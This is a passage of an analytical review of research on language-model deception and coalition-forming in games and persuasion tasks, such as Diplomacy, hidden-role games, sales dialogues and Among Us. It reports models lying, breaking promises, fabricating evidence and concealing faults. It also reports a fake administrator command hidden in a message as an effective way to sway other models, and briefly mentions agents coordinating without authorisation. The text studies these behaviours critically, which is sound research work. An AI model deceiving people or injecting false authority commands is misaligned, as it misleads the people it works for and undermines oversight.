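Another experiment began from a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey was told to win the others over in a single negotiation phase, using an assigned method. Each method got 20 trials, and all the targets were copies of Mistral-Small. Lying persuaded a target to move away from "enemy" 11% of the time. A sincere apology also did markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which achieved very little. The most effective method, at 31%, was to hide a fake administrator's command in the message.

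Lying and apologising were therefore both useful in this position. The experiment can't show which method a model would have chosen, because the researchers made that choice.

### Announcing one move and making another

Simpler games make it easier to see when a lie would help. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) gave models two-choice games with the payoffs written out and prompted each model to earn as many points for itself as possible. In one example, the model earns 20 points if its choice matches the other player's, and the other player earns 20 if it doesn't. This is the matching-pennies game again, so a lie can help only if the opponent hears it before choosing and believes it.

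*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that models spontaneously misstate their intended actions when it benefits them. Taylor and Bergen also found that reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought when their message and action didn't match. This makes it less likely that the mismatches were careless slips, although a model that reasons for longer also has more chances to change its plan.

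Bhandary and colleagues built a larger game during a workshop in June 2026. It had 20 agents, all run by GPT-5-mini, each connected to about five neighbours. Every agent had industry, some of it polluting, and military force. On each turn, an agent could build more and attack one neighbour. An attacker with 8 units of force that hit a neighbour with 5 won the battle, lost 5 and used the remaining 3 to seize up to 3 units of industry. Polluting industry and excess military force used up a shared biosphere, and if it ran out, everyone lost. The agents could win together by surviving for 40 turns, or one could win alone by eliminating all the others.

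The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore the biosphere. The agents could mislead each other only about their next attack. Each could announce whom it would attack on the following turn, or that it would attack nobody. In some runs the researchers told the agents in the prompt that lying was allowed, and in some the agents could see how often each neighbour's past announcements had been true.

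The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. Without permission to lie, 44% didn't match. With permission, 65% didn't. The mismatches were of three kinds:

- A bluff was an announced attack that never came. Bluffs made up roughly a quarter of announcements without permission to lie and about 30% with it.
- A diversion was an attack on a different neighbour from the one announced. Permission doubled these from 17% to 34%.
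- A backstab was an attack after a promise not to attack anyone. These stayed between 0.4% and 2%.

Bhandary and colleagues call all three lies, but their test is weaker than one that requires causing a false belief. Each agent announced its attack a turn ahead. By the time it acted, it had seen its neighbours' announcements and their new strength, so it might have had good reason to choose another target. Some of the 44% must be changes of plan. The extra 21 percentage points are better evidence of deliberate deception, since permission to lie gives an agent no new reason to reconsider its target, though it might make agents take their announcements less seriously.

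The low rate of backstabbing may be misleading too, because it is a share of all announcements, including threats, which can't turn into backstabs. The rate that matters to a neighbour is how often agents attacked after promising peace, which could be much higher than 2% if few agents made that promise.

When all the agents in the study had permission to lie, the average survival rate rose from 26% to 40% without records of honesty, and from 32% to 47% with them. These figures compare whole populations, so they don't show whether lying helped the agent that lied. To test that, researchers would have to compare liars with honest agents in the same game, or give only a few agents permission to lie.

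Records of past honesty come closest here to changing the agents' incentives while keeping their objective fixed. If the mismatches were calculated lies, records should have made them less attractive, because neighbours could stop believing a known liar. The overall rate of mismatches hardly changed, though backstabbing fell. Perhaps bluffs and diversions did an agent little harm even when its neighbours remembered them, or perhaps many of them weren't calculated.

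Telling agents how much of the biosphere was left also had little effect on how often they misreported their plans. According to the paper's introduction, this information reduced lying, but the rate in the results was 65% to 70% with or without it. The information changed only the mix of lies, with more bluffs and fewer diversions.

### Selling, advising, fundraising and bargaining

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, came closer to varying the objective. They had eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3.1, play four roles: a seller inviting a buyer to see a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and a negotiator dividing books, hats and balls. The listener was another language model that was not told to be suspicious.

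Another model, given the true facts, judged whether each of the speaker's statements was meant to deceive. Under the default prompts, which did not ask for deception, it classified about 26% of the statements as meant to deceive. The rate was 40% in the bargaining game, 36% for house sales, 17% for charity and 12% for nutrition. The models therefore appeared more deceptive where the speaker had more to gain at the listener's expense, and somewhat deceptive under all four objectives. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, although the facts, prompts and incentives changed along with the objective.

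The judge could only guess at intentions, and it often missed omissions. In one example, a charity had not helped 100 children. When the donor asked about past successes, the charity worker talked about money raised and a planned kitchen. The judge found no deceptive statement, but the donor ended up believing that the charity had helped 100 children and gave $1.50 of a possible $2. The default prompt for this task had asked the model to inform the donor as accurately as possible.

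To capture such cases, Abdulhai and colleagues measured belief misalignment, the change in the listener's errors per statement:

(errors at the end − errors at the start) / number of statements

If a buyer starts out wrong about one of a house's five features and is wrong about three after four statements, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A buyer who goes from two errors to none over three statements gets −0.67. This score had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratings of 20 people, compared with 0.67 for counting deceptive statements.

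It comes closer to the definition of deception used here, because it measures false beliefs. But the published averages are hard to interpret. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and reported an average of 0.41 under default prompts, which isn't a rate of deception. In the house task, the original scores ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling turned those values into 0 and 1, a conversation that left the buyer as well informed as before would score about 0.67. The average for houses was 0.42, so buyers would, on average, have ended up better informed than they started.

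The nutrition task has another problem. The researchers varied which facts were true, and in one conversation they stipulated that cutting out all carbohydrates boosts energy. The model playing the nutritionist said that this can cause short-term energy loss, since carbohydrates are a main source of energy, but might help in the long run. Abdulhai and colleagues call this moderately deceptive. The answer did contradict the stipulated facts, but it was also ordinary dietary advice, which makes it a poor example of deception.

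Comparisons between prompts are more reliable, because both prompts are scored on the same scale. In the bargaining game, ordering the models to lie raised their scores sharply, while ordering them to "maximize your utility at all costs" lowered their scores, though similar orders could raise them when the goal was less clear. Instructions to be honest didn't always help. In the house task, they raised the larger Llama model's score from the default 0.67 to 0.75, but lowered the score of Google's Gemma 2 from 0.48 to 0.33.

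Further training also had mixed effects. Llama 3.1 comes as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and as a version further trained to follow instructions. In the house task, the larger model's score rose from 0.20 in the base version to 0.67 in the instruction-trained version, but in the nutrition task it fell from 0.52 to 0.33. The instruction-trained version may have been better at pursuing each task's goal, which was a sale in the first and good advice in the second.

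Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller Llama base model on house sales with a reward that penalized misleading the buyer. Its belief misalignment score fell from 0.42 to 0.11, while the standard instruction-trained version scored 0.49. Its task reward also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40. They consider this loss of reward a small sacrifice, but it may mean that misleading buyers had helped a little. A model trained only for task success, by a different method, scored 0.44 for belief misalignment. It earned only 0.40 for the task, so the training hadn't made it a better seller, and we can't tell whether a better one would have lied more.

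### Groups formed on request

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied how alliances form, which none of these experiments recorded. It used six agents: two copies each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The agents divided into groups to answer questions that needed mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, the software asked every agent whether it preferred to stay in its group or join another, and one agent could move. A division was stable if no agent preferred to move on its own.

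The study covers 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six conditions. Two conditions used simple rules for comparison. One grouped agents at random, and the other put each agent wherever its immediate share was largest. When the researchers just asked the models for their preference, 41.8% of episodes ended in a stable division, fewer than the 52.1% under the second rule. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the figure to 58.4%, and prompting the models to work through each group's skills, overlaps, likely performance and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%.

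The researchers prompted these coalitions by asking the agents to choose a group and, in the most successful condition, telling them what to consider. The agents had no promises to break, and the study assumes that they reported their preferences truthfully.

It isn't clear that the agents had a reason to form groups. The paper calculates a group's value by taking the best member's score in each of the three skills, averaging these scores and subtracting a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members share the result equally. One GPT-4 agent had an average skill of 0.72, so it would get 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57 alone. Even a pair that had the highest score of any agent in every skill would average only 0.76. After subtracting the coordination cost of 0.37 and splitting the rest, each member would get less than 0.20.

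By this formula, all six agents would do best alone. Yet in one episode that the paper presents as a success, an agent that was alone joined two others because its mathematical skill would complement their factual knowledge. Either the experiment differed from the published formula, or the prompt's questions about complementary skills influenced the models more than their payoffs did. Either way, this is not good evidence that models form alliances because alliances are useful.

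So Long Sucker would be a better test. The mathematician John Nash and three colleagues designed this four-player game around temporary alliances and inevitable betrayal. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) presents it as a benchmark for AI, but its agents were trained by reinforcement learning and were not language models. Since the game makes betrayal almost unavoidable, the interesting results would be whom an agent betrays and how long it waits.

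### The objectives compared

| Study and task | Objective | Conflict of interest | Wording of the prompt | Deception or alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues, Diplomacy | Control 18 centres | Partial | "Expand aggressively"; nothing on lying | 35–51% of promises broken; some players rated as allies |
| Taylor and Bergen, two-choice games | Own points | Total in the example above | Maximise own points | Models misstated their moves |
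| Bhandary and colleagues, sustainability game | Survive together or win alone | Partial | Permission to lie in some runs | 44% of announcements unmatched, 65% with permission; alliances not measured |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, house | Get the buyer to visit | Partial | Describes a conversation about a house | 36% of statements judged deceptive |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, nutrition | Improve the patient's energy | Slight | Describes a conversation about energy | 12% judged deceptive |
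| Abdulhai and colleagues, charity | Obtain a donation | Partial | Inform as accurately as possible | 17% judged deceptive |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, bargaining | Own points | Partial | Task instructions only | 40% judged deceptive |
| Guo and colleagues, group choice | Share of the group's value | Slight | Asked whether to change groups | Groups formed; deception not tested |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tasks across studies. Broken promises in Diplomacy include failed attempts to help, and unmatched announcements include changes of plan. Only the four tasks from Abdulhai and colleagues share a measure.

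### Familiar games and orders to win

The models' training text almost certainly included writing about Diplomacy, a game known for players betraying their allies. A model might break a promise because it has worked out that doing so will help, or because it is imitating how people play the game in its training text. Duffy and colleagues argue that Diplomacy is too open-ended to memorise. They also suspect that the models had seen little about its strategy, because the models held position so often. Both points may be right, but a model could still have learned that players betray their allies without learning how to play well.

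The sustainability game is much more obscure than Diplomacy, and its agents seldom attacked after promising peace. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't establish that models betray their allies mainly in games famous for betrayal. A fairer test would keep Diplomacy's rules but change its name, map and vocabulary, so that a model would be less likely to recognise the game. In everyday tasks, too, it is hard to tell whether models are repeating deception found in their training data. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may learn to deceive from sales pitches and exaggerated claims in that data, or may infer a goal from the conversation and mislead because it helps.

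Instructions to win raise a different difficulty. Developers usually train language models to be honest, so a model has a competing value of the kind that Thorstad thinks would stop many agents from doing whatever works. If the prompt accepts only 18 supply centres as success, the model may treat honesty as irrelevant in this game, much as people do when they play poker. Its lies would then show that it was willing to follow a game's conventions, and would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

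The experiments that varied the prompt only partly support this. Agents in the sustainability game misreported their plans even without permission to lie, and did so more often with it. Telling bargainers to maximise their utility at all costs made them less misleading. The charity workers misled donors even though the prompt asked for accuracy and no one had told them to win.

Researchers could use Diplomacy to test whether the goal a model is given affects how often it makes a false promise. Duffy and colleagues can replay a single turn 120 times for less than $10, with the board and the earlier messages unchanged. Researchers could choose a turn where the same false promise would help a model conquer Europe, survive or protect Italy. They could then give each goal to a different copy of the model and count how often each copy made the promise.

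## Whether skills learned in games carry over

A language model that plays a werewolf without training on the game may be drawing on stories in its training text. Researchers can see what the games themselves teach a model by training it on some games and then testing it elsewhere. A general skill should still work when the opponent, game and task change. Training OpenAI's agents in hide-and-seek helped them slightly with some new tasks but not with building a shelter. Those agents couldn't talk, so their results don't show whether a habit of misleading others would carry over.

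### Training on wins and losses

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), He, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family on three hidden-role games and held out three others for testing.

| Game | Used for | Hidden side | What the hidden side must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two werewolves among six players | Kill villagers and avoid exile |
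| Undercover | Training | Two of six players, whose secret word differs from the others' | Describe their word without standing out |
| Insider | Training | One of five players, who alone knows a secret word | Escape the vote once someone has guessed the word |
| Spyfall | Testing | One of four players, who alone doesn't know a secret location | Answer questions as if they knew it |
| Resistance | Testing | Two spies among five players | Join missions and sabotage three of them |
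| Chameleon | Testing | One of five players, who alone doesn't know a secret word | Escape the vote or guess the word |

The models first learned to imitate GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, using only turns from 292 games that those models had won. They were then trained by reinforcement learning in games where the model in training played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other team. The reward depended only on which team won, apart from a penalty for replies the software couldn't read.

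The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares several attempts at the same task. Here, the model played each deal eight times with the same seats and roles. The algorithm subtracted the average reward of the eight games from each game's reward, then divided by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a model that wins two games out of eight has an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. Each win then scores about 1.7 and each loss about −0.6. The algorithm makes every turn in the winning games more likely and every turn in the losing games less likely, whether or not that turn affected the result. If all eight games end the same way, the model learns nothing from that deal.

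The main run lasted 180 updates of 288 games each, or nearly 52,000 in total. The researchers then tested the model on 720 fixed deals, 60 for each side of each game. In these tests, the model played every seat on its team.

### New games

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B won 33% of the time in the games later used to train it. Its win rate there rose to 57% after imitation and 81% after reinforcement learning, in which it learned from wins and losses. In the three unseen games, it won 39% of the time before training, 40% after imitation and 54% after reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore helped only in the games it covered, while reinforcement learning also helped in new ones.

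The 54% is probably optimistic, because He and colleagues report the main run at the point where it did best on the unseen games. When they repeated the run, the model reached 51% after 60 updates, then dropped to 38% by update 180, slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. They also did ten runs with half as many games per update, which all ended above the 40% that imitation had achieved, averaging 46% and ranging from 41% to 51%. An improvement of around 6 percentage points is therefore more realistic than one of 15. Results on the training games were much more stable and improved in every run.

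Training for longer made the main run worse at new games. Between updates 180 and 240, its win rate rose from 81% to 86% on the training games but fell from 54% to 45% on new ones. The model was overfitting, learning habits that helped in the games it practised but didn't work elsewhere. Its speeches in the training games became more formulaic, and the share that reused a template from another deal rose from 9% after imitation to 18%.

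Most of the decline came from two hidden roles, the spies in Resistance and the Chameleon. Between updates 180 and 240, the spies' wins fell from 52 to 27 out of 60 games, and the Chameleon's fell from 58 to 40. Their combined loss of 43 wins was larger than the net loss of 35 across all the unseen games. The spies sabotaged 60% of their missions at update 240, down from 98%. Caught Chameleons guessed the secret word correctly 37% of the time, down from 92%, and one guessed its own clue.

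At its best point, the model had 196 wins in the unseen games, 110 of them in the same two roles. But a spy can win more often by always choosing sabotage, and a Chameleon by guessing better, without lying any better. The higher win rate in unseen games is therefore weak evidence that deception carried over.

The results of a 17-game tournament suggest the same thing. Reinforcement learning raised the ratings of all three model sizes in hidden-role games, and of the smallest and largest models in bargaining. It made no significant difference in bluffing games, where a general ability to mislead should have been useful.

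### A new opponent

He and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never met in training. These are its win rates over all six games:

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, training opponent | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority, new opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Hidden side, training opponent | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
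| Hidden side, new opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

The majority side improved by about the same amount against both opponents. The hidden side improved by more than 22 points against the opponent it had trained with but not at all against the new one. He and colleagues suggest that the learned deception had adapted to the training opponent.

That explanation is plausible because the two sides need to persuade different listeners. In the tests, copies of the same model filled every seat on a team, so majority players could coordinate by convincing copies of themselves, while hidden players had to mislead the other model. In Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia games, a deceiver's success also depended heavily on the listener.

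One game of Werewolves shows how much the majority's coordination relied on its players being copies of one another. The Seer named two suspects and complained that they wanted the group to target Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the complaint word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf. Players that talked differently might not have joined in. The majority's gains carried over to a new opponent, but nobody tested them with new teammates.

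Imitation helped the hidden side against the new opponent, raising its win rate from 27% to 37.5%. Some of this gain may come from clearer speech, since the share of incoherent speeches fell from 17% to 5%. Reinforcement learning then didn't raise the win rate further. With only one training opponent and one new one, we can't tell whether deception is inherently hard to transfer or the model needed more varied opponents, as He and colleagues suspect.

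### How the models deceived

To see how the model's behaviour changed, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the model's speeches without telling Claude how much training the model had received. They discarded any label whose supporting quotation did not appear in the speech. They also tested the model outside games using AI-LieDar, a set of conversations that Su and colleagues published in 2025. In these, an assistant has a reason to hide something from a person, such as a fault in a product's zipper. Another language model played the person.

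| Behaviour | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden player accuses a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Hidden player states a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Hidden player tells a white lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant states an outright falsehood | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| Assistant conceals or equivocates | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
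| Assistant is truthful | 16% | 26% | 21% | 24% |

The first three rows are shares of speeches, and the last three are shares of 290 conversations. In the games, reinforcement learning moved hidden players towards accusations that the record couldn't disprove. After 240 updates, for example, a Resistance spy said that a loyal player's "consistent push for himself is very suspicious". Nobody can check that the way they can check a claim about who voted for whom.

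He and colleagues left Undercover out of the count that showed a fall in stated falsehoods. At update 180, hidden players in that game described the other side's word as if it were their own in half of their speeches, so the model still made false statements where the game called for them.

In the conversations, outright falsehoods became less common and partial lies more common, while the share of truthful answers didn't change significantly after imitation. If hidden-role games taught a general willingness to deceive, truthful answers should have become rarer. The untrained model was the least truthful, even though the imitation stage had included winning turns by players on the hidden side.

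The model may have carried over a preference for claims that are hard to disprove, since its statements changed in the same direction in the games and the conversations. This would matter in practice because a customer can spot an assistant's false statement more easily than a vague one. However, the researchers didn't train a comparison model for equally long on tasks without deception, so any long reinforcement learning run might have had this effect. The shift was also largest at update 240, when the model had overfitted and its speech in the unseen games had deteriorated. By then it took no action on about 4% of its turns in the conversations, up from 0.1% after imitation, so some of its vagueness may just be poor performance.

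### A conflicting result

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), a team led from Peking University, reached a less favourable conclusion about training on wins and losses. They trained a model separately on six games, giving it a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. In Werewolf, its average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where players approve teams for missions and a hidden evil side tries to make the missions fail, the average rose from 0.23 to 0.39. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of Werewolf, the average ended close to where it began.

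Zhang and colleagues blame the reward, which comes only at the end of a long conversation. A villager can identify both werewolves correctly and still lose because the others vote badly. The algorithm then discourages the villager's good accusations along with everything else it said. The Carnegie Mellon study had the same problem, so differences in design must explain at least part of the conflict between the results.

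One difference is that the Carnegie Mellon model had already imitated strong players and was winning 57% of its training games when reinforcement learning began, while Zhang and colleagues describe no such stage. A weaker model more often loses every attempt at a deal, and then it learns nothing from that deal. If all deals were equally hard, a model that wins 57% of the time would get the same result in all eight attempts on about 1% of deals. For a model that wins 23% of the time, as the Avalon model did at the start, the figure would be about 12%. Those extra uninformative deals would slow learning but wouldn't stop it.

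The two teams may also have compared different kinds of games during training. For each comparison, He and colleagues used games in which the model had the same role and seat. Zhang and colleagues compared games that started from "the same or comparable" conditions, and their model changed roles between games. If they compared an easy win as a werewolf with a likely loss as a villager, the algorithm would have rewarded what the model said as a werewolf for an advantage that came from the role.

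How the two studies measured progress could matter most. He and colleagues used the same 720 deals each time, with the trained model in every seat on its team. Zhang and colleagues relied on the training rewards of a single player, whom the untrained players could outvote. The Carnegie Mellon model gained about 11 percentage points in its first 60 updates, which would be hard to see in a reward curve that swings between 0.88 and 0.38.

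Training on wins and losses did work in the Peking experiments when a single decision settled the game. In Avalon, a good player called Merlin knows who is evil. If the good side completes its missions, the evil Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin. A model that always played the Assassin improved steadily, while models in three other roles did not. The Assassin model also learned to say little before its final choice, often agreeing briefly with the others.

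### Rewarding parts of the game

Zhang and colleagues got clearer results when they rewarded specific skills. Training Qwen2.5-7B to identify hidden players raised its accuracy in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. They also trained models to influence other players' decisions. The other players voted on a proposed mission, read a message from the trained model and voted again. The reward depended on whether the final vote and the change in votes went in the direction the model was meant to push. All five models improved, by 10.6% to 21.3%.

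Comparing votes before and after the message measures influence better than winning does, but it doesn't show whether the message was true. A task in One Night Werewolf comes closer to rewarding deception. The model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf does, and received a reward for drawing other players' votes to someone else. The rate at which players voted for its chosen target rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B but only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. Like the results from the bonus that Aitchison and colleagues gave for misleading actions, this shows that models can learn to deceive when rewarded for it.

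The researchers then combined rewards for identifying roles, influencing votes and reaching intermediate goals, and trained all the players on one side together. In nine-player Werewolf, the village's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. They describe winning as an outside check because they didn't reward it directly. But the check wasn't very independent, because the intermediate goals included exiling werewolves, which is how the village wins.

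The trained villagers also won between 72% and 96% of their games against nine other models that played the werewolves. This agrees with the Carnegie Mellon finding that majority-side skills carry over to new opponents. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same test on trained werewolves, so their results are not evidence against the finding that deception failed to carry over. Some of their results are provisional, including a training curve they call a placeholder.

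### Lies told by honest players

A reward for helping others reach the truth can also produce lies. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on a simplified Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. Before the discussion and after each message, the software asked every living crewmate whom it would vote for. It then paid a crewmate for its message according to

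reward = B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates give to the true impostor. Suppose three crewmates start at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a message moves them to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The sum rises from 0.9 to 1.5, so the speaker earns 0.6. A separate training signal taught crewmates to work out the impostor's identity from what they saw and heard.

With both additions, crewmates won about twice as often as those trained only with the game's ordinary rewards. Most of the gain came from learning to listen rather than from the reward for speaking. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they changed only the prompt. Telling Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence others cut its win rate from 21% to 12%, but telling it to work out the hidden roles as well raised it to 34%. This suggests that influence is of little use to players who are wrong about whom to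 accuse.

Sarkar and colleagues noticed that crewmates often made up evidence to get enough votes against the real impostor. This could leave the other crewmates with a false belief about what the speaker had seen, even though they were right about the impostor. Nobody had assigned these players a deceptive role or rewarded them specifically for saying false things. The reward didn't depend on whether the evidence was true, so a false statement that led to the right vote received the same reward as a true one.

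This is some of the best support for the convergent-skill reading in any hidden-role game, because the lying served an objective that seems to call for honesty. But the evidence is only qualitative, and the researchers don't report how often crewmates lied. The model also often invented details about the game before this training, so some of the false evidence may have begun as mistakes that the reward didn't discourage or happened to reinforce.

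The crewmates still played well on maps and in group sizes that they hadn't trained on, and they won between 51% and 56% of games against impostors that had trained to beat them. Those impostors received the opposite of the crewmates' reward for messages and learned to answer accusations by accusing someone else.

Early versions of the training also produced a strategy that could not have carried over. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped talking. Only the impostor then spoke, so they voted it out. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an impostor that also kept quiet. The researchers prevented it by freezing one crewmate so it couldn't adopt the others' habits.

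The silent crewmates were coordinating, but they shared a reward and so were not allies. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an account of agents coordinating without authorisation during an evaluation. Those agents shared a task, so they were not rivals forming an alliance either.

### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Companies are more likely to train models to attract customers than to play Werewolf. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people chose which of two messages they preferred. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

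The researchers trained the models to produce more messages like the ones most of the audience had chosen. In a second version, they also trained them to predict the audience's comments. They then had GPT-4o look for problems in messages about 1,024 new items for each task:

| Objective | What GPT-4o looked for | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
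| Sales | Unfair or deceptive selling | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Unfair or deceptive selling | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Votes | Figures absent from the source | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Votes | Figures absent from the source | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Attention | Figures absent from the source | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Attention | Figures absent from the source | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

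El and Zou call this trade of honesty and safety for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain". Misleading or unsupported content became more common under all three objectives for Qwen, while for Llama it increased in sales and campaigning but fell on social media. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, a detail that wasn't in the description. In another, it reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

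The percentage increases that El and Zou emphasise make the changes look larger than they are. Qwen's 57% increase in deceptive selling is a rise from nine pitches to about 15 out of 1,024. The test for deception in campaign statements and social media posts is also less strict than the definition used here, because it flags any figure missing from the source, even if the figure is true or nobody believes it. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, deceptive selling still increased on average, but unsupported figures in campaign statements did not increase, and the results for social media were mixed.

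This experiment comes closer than the games to changing the objective while keeping the incentives similar. In all three tasks, two messages compete for an audience that can't see the source or punish a false claim, so the chance of detection in the condition for a profitable lie is zero. El and Zou note that real users could check claims and penalise invented ones, which might reduce the effect.

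The evidence that the misleading content helped the models win is weaker. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won only about 50.1% or 50.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, depending on the training method. Llama's posts won more often and contained fewer unsupported figures. Comparing the success of accurate and misleading messages from the same model would show whether deception helped or just came with a more confident style.

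The ability to persuade did carry over from simulated customers to real ones. People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. El and Zou did not test whether dishonesty carried over from one objective to another, for example by having a model trained on sales write campaign statements. The increases in dishonesty they found under different objectives therefore arose separately. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, but it doesn't show that a model that learns to mislead customers will also mislead voters.
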